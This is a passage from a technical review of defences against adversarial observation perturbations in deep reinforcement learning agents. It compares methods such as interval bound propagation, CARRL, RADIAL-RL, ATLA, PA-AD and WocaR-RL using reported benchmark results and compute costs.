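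Even a correct search gives only a lower bound on the worst harm, because a more harmful observation may lie elsewhere in B(s). Training that minimises the harm at the ŝ found by the search can therefore reduce that harm without reducing the worst harm. In the one-pixel example, a search that always ended at x = 1 would lead training to flatten the smaller hill and leave the larger one unchanged. Training could also change the network so that its gradients no longer lead the search to the harmful observations.

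Zhang and colleagues therefore also solve the inner problem by convex relaxation. This computes an upper bound on the harm over all of B(s), so reducing the bound limits the true maximum.

### Results with both solvers

Zhang and colleagues tested their PPO agents with five attacks: random noise, the V(ŝ) attack, Robust Sarsa, a search for the largest change in action, and a combination of the last two. The table lists the average clean reward, then the reward under the attack that lowered it most.

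| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Penalty, SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty raised the attacked reward on all three robots and lowered the clean reward little or not at all. On Humanoid, whose state has 376 dimensions, the clean reward rose, so a smoother policy may be easier to learn there. Because PPO results vary a lot between runs, the training was repeated at least 15 times per robot, and most of the agents trained with the penalty again did better under attack.

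SGLD gave higher attacked rewards than relaxation on all three robots, even though only relaxation gives an upper bound on the harm. One possible reason is that training with a loose bound penalises changes that no real perturbation could cause. With DDPG the results were mixed. SGLD did better on three tasks and relaxation on two, including Inverted Pendulum, where relaxation kept the full 1,000 points under attack and SGLD kept 423. These tests also rely on searches to find attacks, so an untried attack could lower any of the attacked rewards.

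On Atari, relaxation had a clearer advantage. The attack here was a ten-step PGD search with a budget of one grey level.

| Game | PGD training: clean / attacked | Relaxation training: clean / attacked | Certified actions with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
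| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

The last column gives the share of actions that provably stay the same under every perturbation within the budget. For agents trained with PGD, this share was 0 in all four games, including Pong, where the agent kept its perfect score under attack. A successful attack on the Pong agent may not exist, since relaxation is often too loose to certify a network trained without it, but the only evidence of the agent's robustness is that one search failed to find such an attack. For the agents trained with relaxation, extending the attack to 50 steps made no real difference.

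On one GPU, training took about 15 hours with ordinary DQN, 40 with the gradient search, and 50 with relaxation. Using relaxation's upper bound thus took only about a quarter longer than using the search. These totals understate how much both methods slow training, because the penalty was off for the first quarter of training. If that quarter ran at normal speed, the rest took about 3.2 times as long with the gradient search as with ordinary DQN, and about 4.1 times as long with relaxation.

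The penalty did worse in later tests. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* concludes that methods of this kind were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Andam and colleagues retrained PPO agents with the relaxation version of the penalty and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 typically used in earlier work. On Hopper, the lowest reward was 1,129, close to the original result. On Walker2d, it was 401, compared with 2,076 in the original tests, although the agents and the simulator version also differed. They also found that the attack settings most damaging to one defence were rarely the most damaging to another, so testing with a small fixed set of attacks can overstate an agent's robustness.

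The penalty is still useful when added to other robust training methods. Andam and colleagues added it to RADIAL and WocaR-RL, and both became more robust on all three robots tested. On Walker2d, the lowest reward under attack rose from 543 to 3,977 for RADIAL and from 185 to 4,444 for WocaR-RL.

The penalty may be weak partly because its weight is fixed. Andam and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeded a set fraction of the clean return and lowering it otherwise. The lowest reward under attack rose from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d and from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah, but fell slightly on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074. Training on HalfCheetah took 2.5 hours instead of 2.19.

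### Fewer search steps

The simplest way to reduce the search's computation is to take fewer steps. In the PPO example of the previous section, taking one step instead of ten would cut the extra gradient evaluations from 2.0 × 10⁸ to 2.0 × 10⁷. The single step would have to start from a random point, since the gradient of the PPO penalty is 0 at the true state.

Recent work on shorter searches has mostly studied networks that learn from fixed targets, not policies. The closest case to reinforcement learning is *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which trains world models (networks that predict the next state so that a planner can choose actions). Compared with ordinary training, one FGSM step from a random start doubled the number of backward passes, two PGD steps tripled it, and three quadrupled it. The extra steps did not consistently improve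 the results.

Results on image classifiers give more reason for caution. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares low-compute forms of adversarial training, describes catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness can suddenly collapse to almost nothing during one-step training while accuracy on clean images stays high. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) notes that a random start has allowed one-step training to produce classifiers that also resist PGD. If policies can fail in the same way, clean reward would not reveal it, so the designer would have to check by running longer attacks at intervals during training. Those checks would use some of the compute that one-step training saves, but they would need only a sample of states.

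Another approach is to reuse information from earlier searches. One method in *FastAT Benchmark* starts each search from gradients accumulated earlier in training. PPO allows limited reuse because it goes through each batch of states ten times before collecting new ones. A perturbation found in the first pass could be the starting point for the second, when the policy has changed only a little. The search has to start afresh with each new batch.

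## Bounding the worst case without searching for it

Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the harm that any observation in B(s) can cause, without searching for the worst one. The bound is always valid, but it may be much higher than the true maximum.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits to Gowal and colleagues (2019). IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval sure to contain it, and carries the intervals forward one layer at a time. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all the best recent methods for training networks with guarantees.

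Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the true observation s and the radius is the budget ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new one.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose output h is the lead of some other action a over the preferred action a\*, Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*):

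z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 2

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) − 3.5

The true observation is (1, 1) and the budget is 1, so each input can range from 0 to 2. Without an attack h is −3.5, which means that a\* is ahead by 3.5. IBP then takes three steps:

1. Both z₁ and z₂ have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLUs, each value lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output h lies between −3.5 and 2 + 2 − 3.5 = 0.5.

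The upper bound is positive, so IBP can't rule out an attack that makes a look better than a\*, even though no such attack exists. If both ReLUs are on, their sum is 2x₁ − 2, which is at most 2, and if only one is on, its output is also at most 2. The true maximum of h is therefore −1.5. IBP's bound is looser because it takes the worst case for each neuron separately. z₁ and z₂ can't both reach 2 on the same input, since the first requires x₂ = 2 and the second requires x₂ = 0.

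Such errors build up with depth. For example, a layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) gives back the original inputs when applied twice, but IBP widens the intervals by a factor of √2 each time. A network of ten such layers therefore returns its input unchanged, but IBP's output intervals are 32 times too wide.

### Linear relaxations

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range. Only a ReLU whose input could have either sign needs an approximation. The straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above the graph:

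max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l), lies below the ReLU. Replacing the ReLUs with these lines makes the network linear, so a linear function of the inputs bounds its output. The maximum of this function over B(s) is easy to calculate.

In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2, and

h ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 − 3.5 = x₁ − 2.5.

The two effects of x₂ have cancelled. Since x₁ is at most 2, h is at most −0.5. This bound is above the true maximum of −1.5, but it is negative, which proves that no attack within the budget changes the agent's action.

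In a deeper network, the full method computes such lines for every neuron in every layer, because each ReLU needs its own l and u. Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation with a mixed scheme, IBP+Backward, which takes l and u from IBP and traces linear bounds back to the inputs only for the network's final output. During training, they also blend these bounds with plain IBP bounds.

They estimate that IBP takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which fits its two matrix products per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius. The mixed scheme, with an optimisation called loss fusion, takes about three times as much as a forward pass, and the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. A ten-step gradient search, by comparison, takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Training with a bound also requires a backward pass through it, but only one per network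 update.

Relaxation took 50 hours on Atari, compared with 40 for the gradient search, although it should have been faster based on the figures above. The Atari runs probably did not use loss fusion, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a possible improvement. Without loss fusion, the backward trace needs a separate set of coefficients for each competing action.

*Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, notes that until very recently these methods were also limited to a few kinds of network, mostly those built from ReLUs.

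### Training against an upper bound

Let M be the true maximum harm at a state and U the upper bound on it. If training lowers U to 0.1, M must be at most 0.1.

The guarantee depends on the final value of U, not on how far U has fallen. If U falls from 4 to 3, M could still rise from 1 to 2. As long as U is high enough to allow a change of action, it does not guarantee that the agent will keep the same action.

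A loose bound can also damage the policy, because the network can reduce an excessive penalty by responding less to the observation overall. Zhang and colleagues avoided plain IBP because others had found that its loose bounds made training unstable. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried plain IBP with the same DQN penalty in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. The agent kept its perfect score in Pong but scored 0 in BankHeist, even without an attack. Raising the budget slowly from 0 should help, since the bounds are exact at 0.

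Training against a bound also makes the bound tighter. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Hopper with DDPG, where each part of an action lies between −1 and 1. For an ordinary agent, even a tight relaxation confined the action under attack only to an average range of 1.45 out of a possible 2. For an agent trained with a relaxation, plain IBP confined it to a range of 0.025.

### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

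Bounds can also protect an agent that has already finished ordinary training. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced a method for this, called CARRL. If the attacker has moved the observation by at most ε, the true state lies within ε of what the agent sees. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all these states. The agent then takes the action with the highest bound.

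Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian and can either swerve or slow down. At the observed position, swerving has a Q-value of 0.9 and slowing down has a Q-value of 0.7. Across all the positions where the pedestrian might really be, the Q-value is between 0.1 and 1.0 for swerving and between 0.6 and 0.8 for slowing down. An ordinary DQN agent swerves, while CARRL slows down. The bounds also guarantee that slowing down is at most 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 worse than the best action, whatever the true position.

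With linear relaxation, the lower bound for an action has the form

c · ŝ + d − Σᵢ εᵢ|cᵢ|,

where c and d come from the network's weights and the lines that replace its ReLUs. Each part of the observation can have its own budget εᵢ. In the pedestrian simulations, the budget covered only the other agent's position, so the robot could fully trust its other readings.

The guarantee covers the network's Q-values, so it applies to real rewards only if those values are correct. The network also learned these values without an attacker, so CARRL accounts for a false current observation but not for the harm that later false observations could do.

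Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extended version. In Cart-pole, an attack with a budget of 0.075 reduced an ordinary agent's reward from the maximum of 200 to 105. CARRL with an assumed budget of 0.1 restored it to 200. They also tested it on Pong, with an attacker that moved the ball down by up to seven pixels. The agent could check every possible position of the ball, so it needed no relaxation. The score was highest when the assumed budget roughly matched the attacker's.

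Assuming too large a budget makes the agent overcautious. In the pedestrian task, rewards dropped sharply once the assumed budget exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away and never reached its goal. Loose bounds contribute to this overcaution. With a large budget, Everett and colleagues computed a lower bound of 0.16 on one action's Q-value, but the lowest value they found by sampling was 0.3. A large budget also includes states far from the training data, where the Q-values are unreliable. Lütjens and colleagues add that even perfect Q-values wouldn't solve the problem, since if the set of states is large enough, every action may risk a collision in at least one of them.

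Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that uses linear programming to find tighter bounds. For budgets below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time, so CARRL's looser bounds hardly affected its choices.

CARRL adds no computation to training, but it slows down every decision. In the pedestrian task, a forward pass took 1.85 milliseconds with bounds and 0.30 milliseconds without them. In Cart-pole, it took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 milliseconds without them. The networks in these two tasks are small, with at most two layers of 64 units. The time should grow in proportion to network size.

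### Building the bounds into the training loss

Oikarinen and colleagues use IBP during training instead, in a method called RADIAL-RL. Its loss is a weighted average,

L = λ · L(ordinary) + (1 − λ) · L(adversarial),

with λ = 0.8 for DQN. The adversarial part penalises overlap between the Q-value intervals of different actions. If the intervals don't overlap, an attack can't change which action has the highest value. For an action a taken in state s, the loss is

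Σ over y of D(y) · max(0, Q⁺(y) − Q⁻(a) + ½D(y)),

where y runs over the actions, Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the upper and lower IBP bounds, and D(y) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or 0 if it doesn't.

The factor D(y) gives an overlap less weight when the two actions are almost equally good. Suppose Q(s, a) is 10 and every interval has a radius of 0.5. An action worth 9 has an interval that only touches a's, but it adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the loss. An action worth 9.9 overlaps almost completely and adds only 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Training treats D(y) as a constant, so the network can't reduce the loss just by making all actions look equally good.

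The term ½D(y) requires a gap between the intervals equal to half the difference in Q-values. The penalty of Zhang and colleagues requires a fixed gap, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. If the true Q-values of two actions differ by less than 1, the network has to exaggerate the difference to avoid the penalty. In a test on Freeway, the agent trained with the fixed gap consistently overestimated its Q-values.

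The size of the gap strongly affects performance. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the factor from ½ to ¾, the agent's RoadRunner score fell from 44,495 to 4,870. The new score was the same at every attack budget, probably because the agent had learned a simple policy that barely depended on the screen.

They also tried minimising a strict upper bound on the whole DQN loss under attack. This has a more direct justification than the overlap loss, but it worked less well. On RoadRunner, the agent scored 40,815 without an attack and 4,240 under an attack with a budget of one grey level. On Freeway, it scored 21.75 with or without an attack, while the agent trained with the overlap loss scored 33.2 without one.

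For PPO with continuous actions, where there is no list of actions to compare, RADIAL-RL uses a strict upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound uses the lowest probability the policy could give an action under attack if that action turned out better than average, and the highest if it turned out worse.

The next table compares the overlap loss with the relaxation version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Both methods used a training budget of one grey level, and the attack was a ten-step PGD search.

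| Game | Training | Clean | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels | 5 grey levels | Actions certified at 1 grey level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Penalty | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-RL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | Penalty | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-RL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| Pong | Penalty | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
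| Pong | RADIAL-RL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | Penalty | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-RL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

(Oikarinen and colleagues' figures for the penalty differ somewhat from the original ones in the previous section.)

RADIAL-RL's main advantage is against attacks stronger than those it trained for. It also did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On new levels of Fruitbot, an attack of five grey levels reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 26.1 to 8.5, but RADIAL-RL's only from 26.1 to 25.8. However, in Jumper, another ProcGen game, robust training reduced the reward without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels.

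The evidence on simulated robots is weaker. On Walker2d with a budget of 0.075, RADIAL-RL had a reward of 4,475 under an attack designed to maximize the change in action, compared with 3,264 for the penalty and 1,283 for ordinary PPO. But against Andam and colleagues' learned attackers, its lowest reward on this task was 543.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL-RL took 17 hours on Atari, including ordinary training, compared with 35 for the penalty on the same hardware. They also describe RADIAL-RL as roughly six times faster to train, which is consistent with these totals if each includes about 13 hours of ordinary training. On ProcGen, where both agents trained from scratch, RADIAL-RL took about 8 hours and ordinary PPO about 4.

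The saving comes largely from using IBP instead of the mixed scheme. RADIAL-RL performed about as well with the mixed scheme's tighter bounds as with IBP on Pong and BankHeist, and worse on RoadRunner. Loose bounds can therefore be good enough if the loss suits them. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) also applies IBP to Q-values, for an agent that learns to avoid radio jamming.

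### What a certified action guarantees

An action counts as certified if the upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) is at most 0 for every other action a. The last column of the table gives the share of certified actions over whole games.

If every action in a game is certified, an attack can't change the score for that start. Zhang and colleagues obtained this guarantee for their test games of Pong. It doesn't extend to every start, and it is difficult to obtain when even a few actions lack a certificate. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are about mⁿ sequences to check. (The paper prints nᵐ, which swaps the two numbers.) In a game of 1,000 decisions with two possible actions at each uncertified step, there are 64 sequences if 99.4 per cent of actions are certified. If only 60.2 per cent are certified, the number of sequences has 120 digits.

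Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, they use the bounds to list every action that an attack might cause, and make the agent take the one it rates lowest. This needs only one run per game, but the result is an estimate, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest total reward. The test can give a much lower score than a gradient attack such as PGD. In BankHeist, an agent trained with A3C, another method that trains the policy directly, and without any robust training scored 1,103 under a PGD attack of one grey level, close to its clean score of 1,109. Its greedy worst-case reward was 0.5. PGD may have missed the harmful perturbations, or the bounds may have been too loose to exclude actions that no attack could cause.

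A high share of certified actions doesn't mean that the agent plays well. The Freeway agent that scored only 21.75 had all its actions certified. The share also doesn't predict how well the agent plays at larger budgets. In Pong, the agent trained with the penalty had more certified actions than the RADIAL-RL agent at a budget of one grey level, but it lost almost every point at five.

For continuous actions, a certificate can only limit how far the action moves. Zhang and colleagues' relaxation training lowered the bound on the KL divergence from 32 to 0.12 on Hopper, and from 925,140 to 3.5 on Humanoid. The Hopper bound limits the total variation distance to about 0.25. The Humanoid bound gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Even 0.25 is far above the 0.005 needed for a useful guarantee on the return in the earlier example with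 γ = 0.99.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a lower bound on the expected utility of the total reward, where the utility function can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised this bound, especially for large perturbation budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered it because the policies became overcautious.

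## Accounting for the effect of an attack on later rewards

A search that treats each state separately can miss an attack's effect on later rewards, and so can a certificate for a single action. To account for this effect, some researchers train a second agent as the attacker, and others estimate the worst-case value directly.

### Attacks that plan one step ahead

Suppose a robot must choose between a bridge that leads to a reward of 10 and a detour that leads to a reward of 6. A false reading on the bridge can make the robot drive off the edge and earn nothing, while false readings on the detour do no harm. This example ignores discounting.

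At the fork, the robot's Q-values are 10 for the bridge and 6 for the detour. An attack that minimises the Q-value of the chosen action sends the robot onto the detour, where it earns 6. An attacker does more damage by leaving the robot alone at the fork and attacking it on the bridge, so that it earns 0. The Q-values include later rewards, but only those the robot would earn if nobody attacked it again.

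Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, examine four common one-step objectives: making the agent's best action less likely, making its worst action more likely, lowering the expected Q-value, and changing the action probabilities as much as possible. For each one, they construct a small MDP to prove that an attack can meet the objective perfectly without being the strongest attack. In one of these MDPs, the strongest attack makes the agent's best action more likely, because that action leads to the state where a later attack does the most damage.

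### Training an adversary alongside the agent

Because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP when the agent's policy is fixed, any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues build a defence on this, called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to every number in the observation. The algorithm then clips the result to B(s). Training alternates between two steps:

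1. Keep the adversary fixed, run the agent on the false observations, and use the resulting batch to update the agent with PPO.
2. Keep the agent fixed, run the pair again, and use the new batch to update the adversary with PPO, with −r as its reward.

ATLA replaces the gradient search at each state with a learned adversary, which produces a perturbation in a single forward pass. But training needs more simulator steps, which are often the slowest part. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. If the 5 million includes only the agent's steps, the total is 10 million, because the adversary needs its own batch.

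The adversary is the new approximation. It gets one update per agent update, so it is always learning to attack a policy that has just changed, and it may never become the strongest attacker.

Because an agent's history can help it work out its true state, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which retains information from earlier observations. They tested every agent with six kinds of attack, one of which used 100 to 200 learned adversaries per agent. The table shows each agent's clean reward, then its lowest reward under any of these attacks. "Penalty" is the penalty on changes in the policy, with convex relaxation.

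| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

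Agents trained with ATLA alone did worse under attack than agents trained with the penalty on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures show the opposite. Adding memory with an LSTM improved ATLA on every robot, though an LSTM agent trained without an adversary was about as fragile as ordinary PPO.

The combination with the penalty did best on all four, probably because the two parts correct different weaknesses. Training against the adversary teaches the agent to avoid situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adding the penalty helped most on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. But the penalty again requires a search at each state, here with two steps of SGLD. Zhang and colleagues chose SGLD because convex relaxation takes a lot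 of computation for LSTM networks.

More training didn't always make these agents more robust. On Hopper, the combined agent's reward under the Robust Sarsa attack was 3,181 after 80 per cent of training, but 2,244 at the end. The drop may be due to chance, since rewards varied by about 600 between episodes. It could also happen if the adversary switched to new attacks and the agent lost its defence against old ones.

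### Choosing an action before an observation

An adversary has much more difficulty learning to output a whole observation when the observation is an image. For four Atari frames, it must choose 28,224 numbers at every step and learn by trial and error which combinations reduce the agent's reward. Yet a false observation affects the reward only through the agent's action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

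Sun and colleagues use this fact in an attack called policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD). It splits the attacker into a "director", which learns, and an "actor", which only runs a gradient search. Against an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, each step works as follows:

1. The director receives the true state and picks a target action.
2. The actor searches B(s) for an observation that raises the target's score as far as possible above the scores of all other actions.
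3. The agent acts on that observation, and the director learns from the reward −r.

The director only has to learn that "bridge" is a good target at the fork and "off the edge" is a good target on the bridge. The gradient search then finds which pixels to change, using the agent's own network, which the designer has during training. ATLA's adversary instead has to learn the network's weaknesses by trial and error.

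The director's network can also be smaller. With a last hidden layer of 512 units, its output layer needs 9,216 weights for 18 actions, compared with about 14.5 million for a separate output for each of 28,224 numbers.

If the agent chooses at random, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as "more of action 1, less of the others", and the actor pushes them as far in that direction as B(s) allows. Sun and colleagues prove that the best attack of this form is at least as strong as any other. This is because, if only one state's action probabilities change, the agent's value moves steadily up or down along any straight line. So if a shift does harm, a larger shift in the same direction does at least as much.

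These guarantees assume that the actor solves its search exactly, but in most of the experiments it took a single FGSM step. For agents with stochastic policies, the actor's objective also used a bonus for staying close to the direction instead of a strict requirement. PA-AD removes the need to learn in the space of observations, but it brings back the possibility that a gradient search fails to find the right perturbation.

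On Atari, with the same number of training steps, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's score from 46,278 to 0 in RoadRunner and from 21 to −21 in Pong, while a directly trained adversary lowered the scores only to 43,615 and 20. The Pong budget was 0.0002, about a twentieth of a grey level, so an attack this small works only if the attacker can alter the pixel values after they are converted to decimals.

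The advantage was smaller on simulated robots, whose observations are short. PA-AD reduced an ordinary agent's reward on Ant to −2,580, compared with −872 for the direct adversary, but on HalfCheetah it did less damage (−356 compared with −660). Training the attacker on Ant took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 with the direct adversary. PA-AD was also easier to tune. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d. About a fifth brought the agent's reward below 2,000 with PA-AD, but only one did so with the direct adversary.

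A single gradient step was not enough against Atari agents that already had robust training, so Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of PGD for PA-AD and all the attacks they compared it with. An agent in robust training should become harder to attack as it improves, so the actor may need more steps, which would increase the compute needed for defence.

PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's adversary with PA-AD. On Ant, the best ATLA agent earned at least 3,765 under the earlier attacks but only 220 under PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent earned 2,986 under PA-AD. PA-AD also makes adversary training practical on images. In BankHeist, an ordinary agent trained with A2C, a method related to PPO, scored 284 under PA-AD with a budget of three grey levels. A2C with the penalty scored 644, and PA-ATLA scored 757.

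### Learning the worst-case value directly

PA-ATLA still has to collect experience to train its attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which doesn't train an attacker and so doesn't need this experience. WocaR-RL learns a second action-value function, Q̲(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then suffers the most harmful attack at every later step.

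Let A(s) be the set of actions that some false observation in B(s) could make the agent take. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, Q̲ satisfies

Q̲(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ ∈ A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum over A(s′) in place of the maximum over all actions. Liang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to Q̲.

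At the fork, Q̲ is 0 for the bridge and 6 for the detour, so it correctly ranks the detour as safer. But the robot has to choose the detour throughout B(s). If a false reading at the fork can still make it take the bridge, A(s) contains both actions and the worst-case value of the fork remains 0.

The agent can train Q̲ on every step it records in ordinary training, without collecting any experience under attack. When the agent takes action a in the true state s, the reward and the next state are the same whether or not an attack caused the action. The attack enters the equation only through the hypothetical next action a′.

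Liang and colleagues find the set A(s) using bounds on the policy network. When the actions are discrete, an action belongs to the set if its upper bound is higher than the lower bound of every other action. When they are continuous, the set is a box between the lower and upper bounds on each part of the action, and the researchers use 50 steps of gradient descent to search this box for the action with the lowest Q̲. This search covers a few motor commands instead of the whole observation, and it took 18 per cent of training time.

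The bounds may include actions that no attack could cause, so the resulting value is a lower bound on the true worst case. The error can build up over time. If the extra actions lower the minimum by up to 0.1 in every state, the estimate can be too low by up to 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), or 9.9 when γ = 0.99.

This lower bound isn't a certificate, because a neural network only approximates Q̲ and gradient descent may miss the lowest point. In the appendix to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, the algorithm for the PPO version uses interval bounds on actions, but the list of settings specifies PGD. PGD could miss actions that an attack can cause, and the estimate would then no longer be a lower bound.

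**The training objective.** The network for Q̲ learns by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The policy minimises

L = L(ordinary) + κ₁ · L(worst) + κ₂ · L(change).

L(worst) is the average of −Σₐ π(a | s) · Q̲(s, a) over the batch, so reducing it makes actions with a high worst-case value more likely. L(change) is the penalty on changes in the policy, with each state weighted by

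w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

The weight is large where the choice of action matters. In Pong, it was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when all actions led to similar rewards. Without weights, the penalty applies equally to harmless and dangerous states. WocaR-RL does not need an adversary or its experience, but the penalty still requires the inner maximisation, through a search or a relaxation over B(s).

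A larger κ₁ raises the reward under attack and lowers the clean reward. The PPO version increases κ₁ gradually from 0.

(The DQN version mixes the two values in its learning target. As printed, the ordinary value has weight κ₁ and the worst-case value 1 − κ₁. But κ₁ is 0 for the first 2 million steps and rises to 0.5, so the agent would start with only the worst case. The weights are probably swapped.)

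Liang and colleagues compared the methods on the same type of graphics processor. Each reward cell in the table gives the clean reward, then the lowest reward under five kinds of attack, including PA-AD. ATLA and PA-ATLA include memory and the penalty.

| Training | Hopper: reward | Hopper: steps, time | Ant: reward | Ant: steps, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3,705 / 856 | 2 million, 3.0 h | 4,292 / −1,296 | 10 million, 8.9 h |
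| RADIAL-RL | 3,740 / 1,439 | 4 million, 3.2 h | 5,076 / 1,544 | 10 million, 10.2 h |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 5 million, 5.6 h | 5,359 / 220 | 10 million, 12.8 h |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 5 million, 5.2 h | 5,469 / 2,986 | 10 million, 12.3 h |
| WocaR-RL | 3,616 / 2,390 | 2 million, 2.3 h | 5,596 / 3,164 | 7.5 million, 8.7 h |

Compared with ATLA, WocaR-RL used 60 per cent fewer steps and 59 per cent less time on Hopper. On Ant it used 25 per cent fewer steps and 32 per cent less time. (Elsewhere in the appendix, the Ant times are 4 hours for WocaR-RL and at least 7 for ATLA, which doesn't match the table.)

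WocaR-RL saved time on Hopper only because it needed fewer steps to reach a good policy. It took 1.15 hours per million steps and ATLA took 1.12, so estimating the worst case took about as much time as training an adversary. WocaR-RL's lead grew when Liang and colleagues stopped all the methods after the same number of steps. With that limit, the lowest reward on Ant was −349 for ATLA and 1,765 for PA-ATLA.

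WocaR-RL also had the highest reward under attack on Walker2d (2,722, compared with 2,248 for PA-ATLA) and HalfCheetah (4,269, compared with 3,840). Q̲ may not account for all of its lead over the penalty agents, because the settings list an LSTM for WocaR-RL and the penalty agents had no memory.

Differences between runs also make the comparison uncertain. After 2 million steps on Hopper, an ATLA agent under the PA-AD attack earned a reward of 477 in tests by Sun and colleagues but 1,135 in tests by Liang and colleagues. A wider set of attacks can change the results even more. Against Andam and colleagues' learned attackers, WocaR-RL's lowest reward on Walker2d was only 185.

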